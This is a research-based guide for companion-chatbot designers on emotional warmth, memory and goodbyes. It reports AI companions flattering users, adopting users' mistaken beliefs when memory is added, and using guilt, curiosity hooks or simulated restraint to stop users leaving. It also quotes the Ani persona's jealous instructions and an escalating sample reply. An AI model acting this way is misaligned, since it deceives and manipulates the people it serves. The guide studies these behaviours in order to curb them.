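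The design borrows a distinction from research on addiction. *Liking* is the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting* is the drive to have it again. They usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep wanting the next bet while gradually enjoying betting less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting by asking each week how sad people were that the conversations had finished, and at the end how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

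In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose at about the same rate for the others. But the difference in how much people wanted the chatbot grew. Sadness at the end of the week averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions and increased faster over the month, and those participants finished 6 points keener on AI companionship. People who had only a single session showed no such effect a month later.

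The extra warmth had no measurable health benefit. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the warmer ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but a small average effect over a month, which the three-week Replika trial could not do. The study compared warm chatbots with cool ones, so it doesn't show that having a chatbot is useless. Mood improved slightly more after a conversation with a friendly version, by 2.5 points, but that advantage shrank over the month.

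Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and the most intense version put people off. Turning a companion down from 1 to 0.5 might therefore make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at about 0.28, not far below the peak. A company that uses A/B tests of engagement to tune warmth would probably drift towards the peak without knowing it exists.

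Averages can hide a minority in trouble, so the researchers grouped people by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot had risen or fallen. They found that 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which they treat as a signal of developing dependency. But random drift in two unrelated ratings would put about a quarter of people in that group, so the difference between versions of the chatbot is better evidence than the overall share. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional, as they would be in a companion app.

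One in 11 of the invented app's 100,000 weekly users would be about 9,000 people. The pattern falls well short of emotional reliance, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. But people who seek out a companion may well react more strongly than these paid volunteers did.

### What warmth costs in accuracy

Making a companion more affectionate could also make it less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine.

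The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals, which were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. These averages are a safer guide than the paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

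To check whether any extra training makes a model less accurate, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same replies. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better. The warm models did nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a company that relied on those tests would have missed the drop in accuracy.

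The result has held up under some further checking. The 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, compared cold and warm training on only two models, and the cold versions did significantly better in about 90% of conditions. The 2026 paper added GPT-4o, and the figure fell to 79%. Asking for warmth through instructions produced smaller and less consistent losses in reliability than fine-tuning, so teams have some reason to try instructions first.

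It is unclear how far this applies to companions. People may not often ask a companion factual questions while they are upset, and a large company may train its models more carefully than the researchers did. On the other hand, the researchers trained on everyday conversations, which are milder than conversations with a companion, and still found early signs that warm models also approved of users' conduct when they shouldn't have. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer. This looks like the most promising approach, but nobody has yet shown that it preserves both warmth and honesty.

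### Whether the chatbot should claim to feel

Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, argues that companies should completely remove the illusion that a chatbot is a person, including the well-timed "hmm" and claims to enjoy the conversation. Luria says a companion can give emotional support without adding "I also feel that way sometimes". In Luria's view, telling users they are talking to a machine would not be enough, because most already know this and respond socially anyway.

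Evidence suggests that a chatbot's expressed feelings change what people believe about AI. After four weeks, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial who had talked to relationship-seeking versions rated AI as seeming 11 points more conscious than other participants did, and were 5 points more inclined to think it really was conscious. But the steering vector combined claims of feeling with humour and interest in the user, so the trial can't show the effect of removing only those claims. Luria's proposal would also eliminate most companion products, because their customers are paying for a character.

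A narrower rule distinguishes claims the company knows are false from claims that are contested. "I missed you all day" is normally false, because the model wasn't processing anything for that user while the app was closed. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions claimed to be "real" and to think about users while those users were away. A team can prohibit such claims outside clearly marked fiction without settling whether AI systems could ever have feelings. "I like talking about this" is harder to classify. It does less damage, because it doesn't pressure the user to do anything about the chatbot's supposed feelings, and a team might reasonably allow it.

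### Ani

In July 2025, xAI gave paying Grok users a companion called Ani, a 22-year-old anime girlfriend. *xAI Ani System Prompt*, an undated, second-hand copy of the character's instructions, describes Ani as "CRAZY IN LOVE", codependent and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". It tells the model to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to shout expletives when jealous and to start explicit talk most of the time. The copy is probably close to the original. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* quoted several of the same phrases in launch week, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* later reported that Grok's own website exposed the instructions for Ani and other characters.

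Two less lurid instructions matter more to a designer. The first is that the model should avoid asking whether users are comfortable with a topic, because asking "feels unnatural". This removes one of the few points at which a user might have slowed things down. The second is that the model should act on its feelings instead of stating them. A filter that searched for declarations of love would miss this behavior.

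These instructions turn up nearly every setting from the first message. The pace of intimacy seems to depend on a separate scoring system. Grok told Desmarais (2025, *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*) that a user's choices in conversation affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart, although a chatbot is not a reliable source on its own design. MediaPost reported that Ani became more explicit after a certain level of engagement. Common Sense Media's testers later confirmed that spending time with a Grok companion and doing things it "likes" raises the relationship level. A user who wants more affection therefore has to talk for longer, whether or not the conversation helps them.

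xAI had made some changes by January 2026. When Ani launched, the app stores rated Grok as suitable for teenagers or for children of 12 and over. Six months later, app users who gave an age under 18 could choose only Good Rudi. Common Sense Media nevertheless found companions that were possessive and compared themselves with users' real friends, so the jealousy had outlasted the launch. In June 2026, Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, reported that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. That figure is not specific to Ani, but it suggests that xAI would lose a lot of use by toning Grok down.

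The best defence of Ani is that adults know what they are getting. The jealousy is loud and theatrical, and some users may enjoy it as they would a soap opera. This justifies the character's style but not the levels, which reward time spent rather than enjoyment. It also assumes that users can take the drama lightly, which lonely subscribers may be least able to do. Public evidence on how Ani affects its users is lacking, so Ani is better treated as an example of a design than as proof of harm.

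### The opposite mistake

A team that responds to a scandal about excessive warmth by making its chatbot as flat as possible may leave some users feeling worse after they say goodbye to it. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, presumably because a curt answer to a friendly farewell feels like a snub. The 15.8% is probably fewer than 30 people, and they were not in any particular distress.

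A scripted refusal would feel much worse to someone who had just admitted to being desperate than to other users. If a filter catches an emotional exchange and replaces the reply with "I'm not able to discuss this", the company reduces its own risk, but the user learns that confiding in the chatbot gets them turned away. Giving a hotline number without acknowledging what the person said is only slightly better. For ethical reasons, trials have not yet tested such replies on people in distress, so the size of this harm is unknown.

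Warmth alone is not enough either. When Common Sense Media's testers, using teenage accounts, described worrying feelings, Grok's companions answered with lines such as "We'll find the colors together" and did not suggest a parent, counsellor or crisis service. In an emergency, the chatbot has to stay kind and get the person to someone who can help.

A team can check its own data for signs that the chatbot shows too little or too much emotion. If it is too cold, people will repeatedly ask it to talk normally, paste in their own style instructions, or leave straight after disclosing something painful. Too much emotion is harder to spot because it looks like success at first. A useful sign is the pattern from the dose trial, in which enjoyment ratings gradually fell while people became sadder about stopping.

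### Three kinds of cap

A **fixed cap** sets the same limit on how much emotion the chatbot shows to every user. The team can test it thoroughly and describe it in a sentence, and it doesn't require monitoring users. But one level of warmth can't suit both a casual user and a recently widowed one. The choice of level also matters, because users may become most attached when the chatbot shows a moderate amount of emotion.

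A cap that **tightens with signs of reliance** is meant to protect the people who need it. Suppose the invented app has 150 users with heightened attachment, as OpenAI's rate would imply, and a detector that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 120 people correctly and about 2,000 incorrectly, so roughly 19 in 20 of the users whose companion becomes less emotional would not have heightened attachment. If 5% of users had it, which is plausible for a companion app, about two thirds of the flags would be right. A team needs to know how common heightened attachment is among its users before it acts on the flags.

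Even a correct flag can cause harm. If a trusted companion turns distant just after the user reveals how much it matters to them, the user may conclude that being honest was a mistake. If a cap tightens, it should gradually slow the pace of intimacy and reduce romantic declarations, with an explanation to the user, but it should not reduce ordinary kindness.

With a **user-chosen setting**, people pick how affectionate the chatbot is. This respects their judgement and avoids surveillance, and large AI companies already offer choices of tone. But people choose based on early impressions, and Kirk and colleagues found that early ratings overstate how engaging a relationship-seeking chatbot will be later. They also warn that a seemingly superficial choice of tone can change how people see the chatbot and how much AI companionship they want. A sensible version would start at a modest level and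 ask users again after a month. It would ask on a settings screen, because a request in the character's voice could become an emotional appeal.

The three approaches can be combined. A team could prohibit the chatbot from telling any user that it needs them, that their relationship is exclusive or that it is jealous of real people. It could let adults choose how warm the chatbot is and whether to have romance, and tighten limits only on pace. The company would give up some attachment it could otherwise sell, but nothing that the trials have shown to help people.

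### A reply to "you're the only one who understands me"

Suppose a user of the invented app writes this late one evening, with no sign of an emergency. An escalating reply might be:

> "I feel that too. Nobody sees you the way I do, and the hours when you're gone are so empty. You don't have to keep trying with people who don't get you."

In the first sentence the chatbot claims a feeling, in the second it adds exclusivity and need, and in the third it advises the user to give up on other people. The reply never uses the word "love", so a simple filter would let it through, and it would probably get a good rating.

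A cold reply might be:

> "I am an AI and cannot understand you or form relationships. If you are struggling, please contact a mental health professional."

This reply makes none of the claims in the escalating reply, but it corrects a user who has just confided in the chatbot and treats loneliness as an illness. The user may be embarrassed and say less next time. If they have already tried several professionals, the advice will also sound dismissive.

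A warm but bounded reply might be:

> "That sounds lonely, and I'm glad it helps to talk here. I'm an AI and only know what you tell me, so I wouldn't say I understand you better than anyone else could. Did something happen today, or has it felt like this for a while?"

In the first sentence, the chatbot responds to the feeling without endorsing the belief attached to it. In the second, it declines the special status and gives an honest reason without scolding. The question prolongs the conversation, and ending every message with one would be a bad sign, but here the next reply depends on the answer. If the user has quarrelled with a sister, the chatbot can help them work out what to say to her. If they are housebound and have nobody, suggesting that they call a friend would hurt, and it would be kinder to stay on the subject and look for one realistic source of company.

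## Using names, personal histories and emotional state

In the warm but bounded reply, the chatbot admitted that it knew only what the user had told it. After six months of nightly conversations, that can include the names of family members, the user's medical history and what frightened the user most last winter. The team has to decide how much of this to keep and what the chatbot may do with it.

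### How a chatbot remembers

A companion chatbot's language model retains nothing between conversations. A separate memory system saves text about the user and later inserts some of it into the model's prompt. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into extraction, retrieval and insertion.

Suppose a user of the invented app writes on Monday, "My sister Maya's having her gallbladder out on Friday and I can't stop worrying."

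1. **Extraction.** A language model reads the conversation and writes short notes, such as "Sister Maya has an operation on Friday 12 June" and "User is anxious about it".
2. **Storage.** The system saves each note with a date. Many systems also convert the note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that notes on similar subjects have similar numbers.
3. **Retrieval.** On Wednesday the user writes, "Can you help me ask my boss for Friday off?" The system converts this message into numbers too and picks the notes that match it best, perhaps five out of 400.
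4. **Insertion.** The system pastes those notes into the prompt, along with the persona instructions and the new message. The model reads all of it as one piece of text and writes a reply.

A simpler design keeps a running summary instead of separate notes. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o summarised each day's conversation and combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The summaries covered facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and anything it had said about its own identity.

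Users rarely choose what a chatbot saves about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. About half contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure, and 7% contained health details or other data that EU law specially protects. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. These proportions are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories, and its labels for personal data matched human labels only 74% of the time.

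Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had said. They present this as reassuring, but the 65 people with any memories averaged about 32 each, so roughly five per person were not.

### Guessing at mood

The simplest way to infer a user's mood is to instruct the companion's language model to note how the user seems to feel. A company can also train a separate classifier on messages that people have labelled as sad, angry or calm. For voice, software can measure pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and compare them with labelled recordings. The system can also use the time of day, but only by looking for departures from habit, such as when someone who usually writes at seven in the evening writes at 3 a.m. three nights running.

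All of these signals are easy to misread. A user who writes "I'm fine" may mean it, and a message expressing grief may come from a character in a role-play. A cold changes a person's voice, and someone writing at 3 a.m. may be a nurse on a break. Even explicit signals can mislead. Replika's developer told the Italian regulator that users could mark a conversation "happy", "neutral" or "sad", but the marks recorded how satisfied people were with the chat, not their mood.

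No one seems to have published a test of how accurately any companion product detects its users' moods, so a team would have to run its own by asking a sample of users how they feel just after the software classifies their mood. As with flags for heightened attachment, most "low mood" flags could be wrong if few users are low at any one time.

If a chatbot misreads a cheerful user's mood and speaks gently, it does little harm. Saving "user is depressed" is worse, because the note can resurface for months. In *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), one woman said her companion asked "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after she had been in a low mood.

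### One operation, three uses

The user has asked for help with an email to get Friday off, and the note about Maya is in the prompt. The chatbot could use it to do the job better:

> "If this is for Maya's operation, I'd just call it a family medical matter so you don't have to go into detail. Here's a draft."

It could also use the note to make the user feel known:

> "Here's a draft. I'm sure it'll help Maya to have you there on Friday, especially as she hates hospitals."

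Or it could use the note to keep the user talking:

> "We can do the email in a minute. You must be terrified about Maya. What if something goes wrong on Friday?"

The advice about wording makes the email better. Many people would also like the remark about hospitals, which doesn't improve the email but does no harm. The last reply withholds the email, turns worry into terror and asks a question that is hard to leave unanswered. A friend might also ask how the user was coping, but would probably help with the email as well and would not mind a short answer. A team can test a reply like this by asking whether it would still be worth sending if the user wrote nothing back.

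The third kind of reply can appear without anyone on the team planning it. Every retrieval system needs a rule for ranking notes. If it ranks them by relevance to the message, the operation comes up because it falls on the Friday in question. If engineers train the ranking on whether people keep writing, notes about fears and quarrels will tend to rank higher because users reply to them at length. The team should log which notes the system inserts and check whether the painful ones turn up more often than users' requests can explain.

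Guo and colleagues separate permission to keep a fact, to use it and to mention it. Someone may want the chatbot to know about an operation, so that it doesn't suggest a weekend away, but not to bring it up. The researchers interviewed 14 users of companion and character apps, eight of them specifically about memory. One praised a companion for asking whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried, because the question continued a shared activity. Another asked for an iced drink and was reminded that she avoided cold ones. She said, "He does not respect my current choice."

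Guo and colleagues used these interviews to write a set of instructions called Reconsider. Under these instructions, the model checks whether each stored fact is still true, permitted, useful, timely and relevant. It then ignores the fact, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it or asks first. In one test scenario, a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate. A model with ordinary instructions brought up the user's sleeplessness and worries about failing by suggesting putting them aside. With Reconsider, the same model mentioned only "recent tension" and suggested a good meal or a film.

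Two language models compared 400 pairs of replies and chose Reconsider more often, by margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. This is weak evidence because no companion users judged the replies. When the researchers removed only the memory rules from the instructions and retested two of the five models, the full version led the reduced one by only 6 to 8 points, so much of the benefit may come from general advice on conversation.

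### What memory does to closeness and disclosure

Two large trials that randomly switched a chatbot's memory on or off found that memory did little to bring users closer to the chatbot, though designers often assume it will.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, half of the participants had a chatbot with access to the summaries and half had one that started afresh each day. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with memory gave it 84 out of 100 and the others 33. But memory did not measurably change how likeable, engaging or helpful participants found the chatbot, or their emotional and social health after a month. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points, and made AI in general seem 4.5 points more conscious. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, which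 suggests that users can mistake a companion's warm manner for knowledge of them.

In the other trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the previous sessions, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's received neither. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups, so memory did not add to the effect of repeated contact.

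The results on disclosure are less reassuring. People whose chatbot had memory did not report more intimate conversations than the control group, but the researchers' count of pieces of personal information in their messages rose faster, by about 0.25 a session compared with 0.16. The average over the five days was 3.3 with memory and 3.0 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, people disclosed more without noticing, so a survey would not detect it.

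Akbulut and colleagues also looked for overreliance. At the end of the study, participants whose chatbot had memory were no more willing than the control group to accept its impossible suggestions, though they accepted somewhat more of its plausible ones. People in the memory and control groups became less comfortable asking other humans for advice, while those in the questionnaire group did not. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so replaces friends less easily. The comparison with the control group is flawed, because that group's chatbot lacked the instructions to personalise as well as memory. Some of the differences must come from those instructions, since the memory group took less of the chatbot's advice than the control group after the first session, when there was nothing yet to remember.

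Neither trial provides much evidence about people who have confided in the same companion for years. Over a month or less, though, the subject of conversation seems to matter more than memory. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. A team worried about reliance should look at what its memory system encourages people to talk about, as well as how much it stores.

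A chatbot can also draw people out by talking about itself. Guo and colleagues describe a three-week study by Lee and colleagues in which participants disclosed more deeply when the chatbot made disclosures of its own. A companion chatbot would have to invent these, which brings the problems of false claims of feeling. Claiming to remember someone can also backfire. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) presented a chatbot either as familiar or as a stranger. Whether participants found the familiar chatbot's emotional questions intrusive depended partly on whether easier topics, such as books and music, had come first. One participant who talked to the stranger still described "a strong sense of friendship".

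### Names, and people who never signed up

There seem to be no experiments on the effect of a companion using the user's own name. The evidence on the chatbot's name is slightly better. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Araujo in which a chatbot with a human name and informal language seemed more humanlike than one with a machine's name and formal language. The name and the language changed together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name.

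Borges and Gill argue that names on a screen now matter less than an AI agent's place in someone's life, for instance whether it has its own phone number and belongs to the same group chats as the user's friends. Borges built such an agent, called Liv, on Anthropic's Claude, put it into WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months and interviewed twelve members. One friend was hurt that Liv had not responded to a photograph of her baby. The evidence comes from one builder and a circle of acquaintances, with no comparison group, so it can't show which feature caused her reaction.

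Their point about consent is stronger because it doesn't depend on sample size. People who accept an agent in a group haven't necessarily agreed to let it process and keep what they post. The mother could see that Liv had ignored her photograph, but not that the picture might now be in a memory store belonging to one member of the group.

The same problem exists in a private chat. Maya has never used the app, and it now holds the date of her operation.

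### When memory makes the chatbot agree

The evidence that memory makes chatbots more sycophantic is stronger than the evidence that it makes people feel closer to them. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer generated conversations in which a user voiced a mistaken belief. They then asked models related questions, giving them either the full conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model answered correctly without any history but adopted the user's mistake with it.

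On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% of the time with notes from Mem0, a popular memory system. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The main cause appears to be the way notes are extracted, which keeps what the user believed and leaves out the reply that corrected it. After one angry evening, a companion might store "User's sister has never cared about her" and lose the part of the conversation where the user wondered whether that was fair.

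The damage is partly reversible. When the simulated user accepted the correction during the conversation, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Saving the assistant's replies, or summarising the history instead of extracting sentences from it, also reduced sycophancy.

Giving a model a profile of the user can also make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave 14 models messages that invited agreement and measured how often they agreed inappropriately. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised that rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user and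 not just on the extra text. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

Those users were synthetic, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. Memory profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to side with the user over a personal conflict and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. After its sycophancy episode in 2025, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made the problem worse but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The later studies make a broad increase look likely, though its size depends heavily on the model. A team should test its own model on the same questions with memory on and off, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the memory system.

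Companion chatbots can also make the mistake of confirming a user's reference to something that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-level sycophancy. From a companion, it would sound like affection, as in "Of course I remember that night."

### What to keep and for how long

Each way of limiting memory also takes something away from users.

| Limit | What it guards against | What users lose |
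|---|---|---|
| Memory off until the user turns it on | Saving things nobody asked it to save | Continuity, especially for people who never find the setting |
| Some categories never stored | Misuse, leaks or sale of the most sensitive facts | They must explain an illness or a death again each time |
| Some facts never used to prompt further use | Painful memories as bait, in a chat or a notification | Being asked about something they wanted to talk about |
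| Expiry | Old moods and finished crises coming back | Anniversaries, long stories and slow changes |
| A page to inspect and delete notes | Errors and unwelcome guesses | Some of the illusion of a friend who simply remembers |

The default setting for memory matters most, because many people will never change it. The case for having memory on is that a companion that forgets everything is a poor one. Guo and colleagues' interviewees complained about forgetting as well as intrusion, and the trials found little average harm from memory. The case against is that people who haven't chosen to have a record may not realise how much of their life is in it, and the record can remain after they stop trusting the company.

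Memory settings can differ by type of information. The invented app could remember practical facts by default, such as a name or a dislike of phone calls, and tell users so at the start. It could ask before saving anything about health, sex, mood or other people's private affairs. As with the choice of warmth, the request should appear outside the conversation and not in the companion's voice. Users would quickly tire of being asked every time, so they should be able to give a standing answer for each category.

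Expiry works best when the time limit depends on the kind of fact. The chatbot could delete the note about Maya two weeks after the operation unless the user mentions it again, and delete a mood at the end of the conversation. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees preferred that the chatbot not keep a temporary mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". The chatbot should keep facts about a fictional character until the story ends.

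The page for inspecting notes should show the system's guesses as well as the facts. Users may dislike finding "seems lonely at weekends" on the list, but they need to see a guess to correct it. In a system like the one Kirk and colleagues used, deleting Monday's note would leave the same fact in Monday's summary and in the weekly summary built from it. The team has to find and rewrite those summaries too, or the companion will ask about Maya a week after the user deleted the note about her.

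The team must also enforce a ban in software. If the team only tells the model not to mention the operation, the note is still in the prompt and can still influence the reply. The limits may be too loose if users repeatedly correct the chatbot, delete its notes about their moods or ask it to drop a subject. If users keep retyping the same background, the limits are probably too tight.

### The fine on Replika's developer

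Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. In the best-known legal case on a companion chatbot's use of such data, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's US developer, Luka, on 2 February 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In June it suspended the order on conditions that included a clearer privacy policy, an age gate, and simple ways for users to see, correct and delete their data.

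The Garante fined Luka €5 million on 10 April 2025. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing at the time of the 2023 order. Its privacy policy was inadequate, and the company had no way of checking users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. The Garante also found the newer age checks deficient and ordered Luka to comply with the law. It left the data behind Replika's language model to a separate inquiry.

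Luka's defence matters to every companion company. Garante privacy's decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records the company's argument that it did not collect sensitive data, and that users who volunteered such details in conversation had explicitly consented to the processing. This is hard to accept, because a person who tells a companion about a diagnosis wants a kind reply and may not know that the company will keep the information or what else it might do with it. A user also cannot consent on Maya's behalf.

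The fine does not appear to settle whether talking to a chatbot counts as explicit consent. The 2023 order cited Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers health and other sensitive data, but the Board's list of the articles Luka breached leaves it out. The penalty concerns the missing legal basis, the privacy notice and the safeguards.

Luka has challenged the decision in court, and no ruling appears to be public as of December 2026. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine on OpenAI. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point, with implications for how European regulators handle cross-border cases. Luka had told the Garante that its only establishment in the EU was in the Netherlands, so it may be able to make a similar argument. A win on those grounds would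 leave open whether Replika's use of people's confidences was lawful.

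## Handling goodbyes, notifications and paid rewards

The company's interests and the user's differ most clearly when the user wants to leave, has been away for a while, or reaches a feature that costs money. For example, a companion that has stored a note about Maya's operation could bring it up just as the user says goodnight, and the user would probably stay to answer. The chatbot will do something at each of these moments even if the team never decides what it should do.

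### How companion chatbots reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of real conversations for 60 farewell phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. More than half of the longest conversations contained one. A company can therefore detect many departures with a simple word list, and can use it either to let people leave or to try to keep them talking.

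The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran this test 200 times on each app, using a new account or conversation each time, and two of them judged whether the companion's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

| App | What the researchers talked to | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
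|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Popular characters, picked at random | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Popular characters, picked at random | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | A newly created companion each time | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | Popular characters, picked at random | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | New conversations opened by software | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | New conversations opened by software | 0 | 0% |

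The paper's 37.4% average excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. None of Flourish's 200 replies were manipulative, so including it lowers the average to 31%, or 374 of 1,200 replies. Flourish shows that a companion can say goodbye without manipulation, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to identify the cause. Finding no manipulative replies in a sample of 200 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

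De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. About a third (34%) suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the character acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, for example by grabbing an arm. Another 3% ignored the goodbye.

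Some of these judgements are open to dispute. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and few people would call that manipulative. But even excluding every reply that used this tactic, about a quarter of the replies on the five apps would still count as manipulative. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship.

### What makes people stay

To test whether such lines work, the researchers built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and paid 1,161 people $3 each to talk to it for 15 minutes. The software then told participants to send one of three farewells. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

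After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages, so most sent none. After a curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they sent an average of 3.60. The paper describes the effect as "up to 14×", which is right if it refers to the increase, since 3.37 extra messages is more than 14 times 0.23. The multiple is large because the starting number is small. The hook produced three or four more messages of about five words each and kept people for another 82 seconds. Anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to write at least one message.

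An extra 82 seconds is a short time for one person, but if the invented app had 20,000 goodbyes a week and the effect carried over, the hook would add about 67,000 messages and 455 hours a week to conversations that people had been trying to end.

Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and expected enjoyment after the chat. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the hook's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative lines, but not for extra time, which is consistent with people sending a short retort and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use.

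People's later ratings are weak evidence of why they acted. A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people is more convincing because it compared the hook directly with a neutral goodbye. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment almost unchanged. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

Some people also kept writing out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative line. About 43% of these people answered courteously, and 75% said again that they were leaving, though a dashboard would count all their replies as engagement. One participant answered a needy message from Jessie by saying that it had been "more than enough".

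A real app would probably produce different numbers, because the participants were paid, had only one session each, and said goodbye when the software told them to rather than when they needed to leave. A user with a reason to leave might ignore the hook, and almost any user might by the tenth night. But guilt could matter much more to someone who has had the same companion for two years than it did to participants who had known Jessie for 15 minutes.

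### The missing commercial check

Companies that annoy their customers usually lose some of them, which gives a team a commercial reason to drop an unpleasant tactic. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative goodbyes would drive users away. They asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app, showed them one exchange, and measured their intention to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The table compares their answers with the behaviour of the people who talked to Jessie.

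| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (separate experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Lines that used restraint or neediness raised the intention to quit by 28 and 24 points, respectively. If real users acted on that intention, a company that tracked cancellations would soon have a commercial reason to remove those lines.

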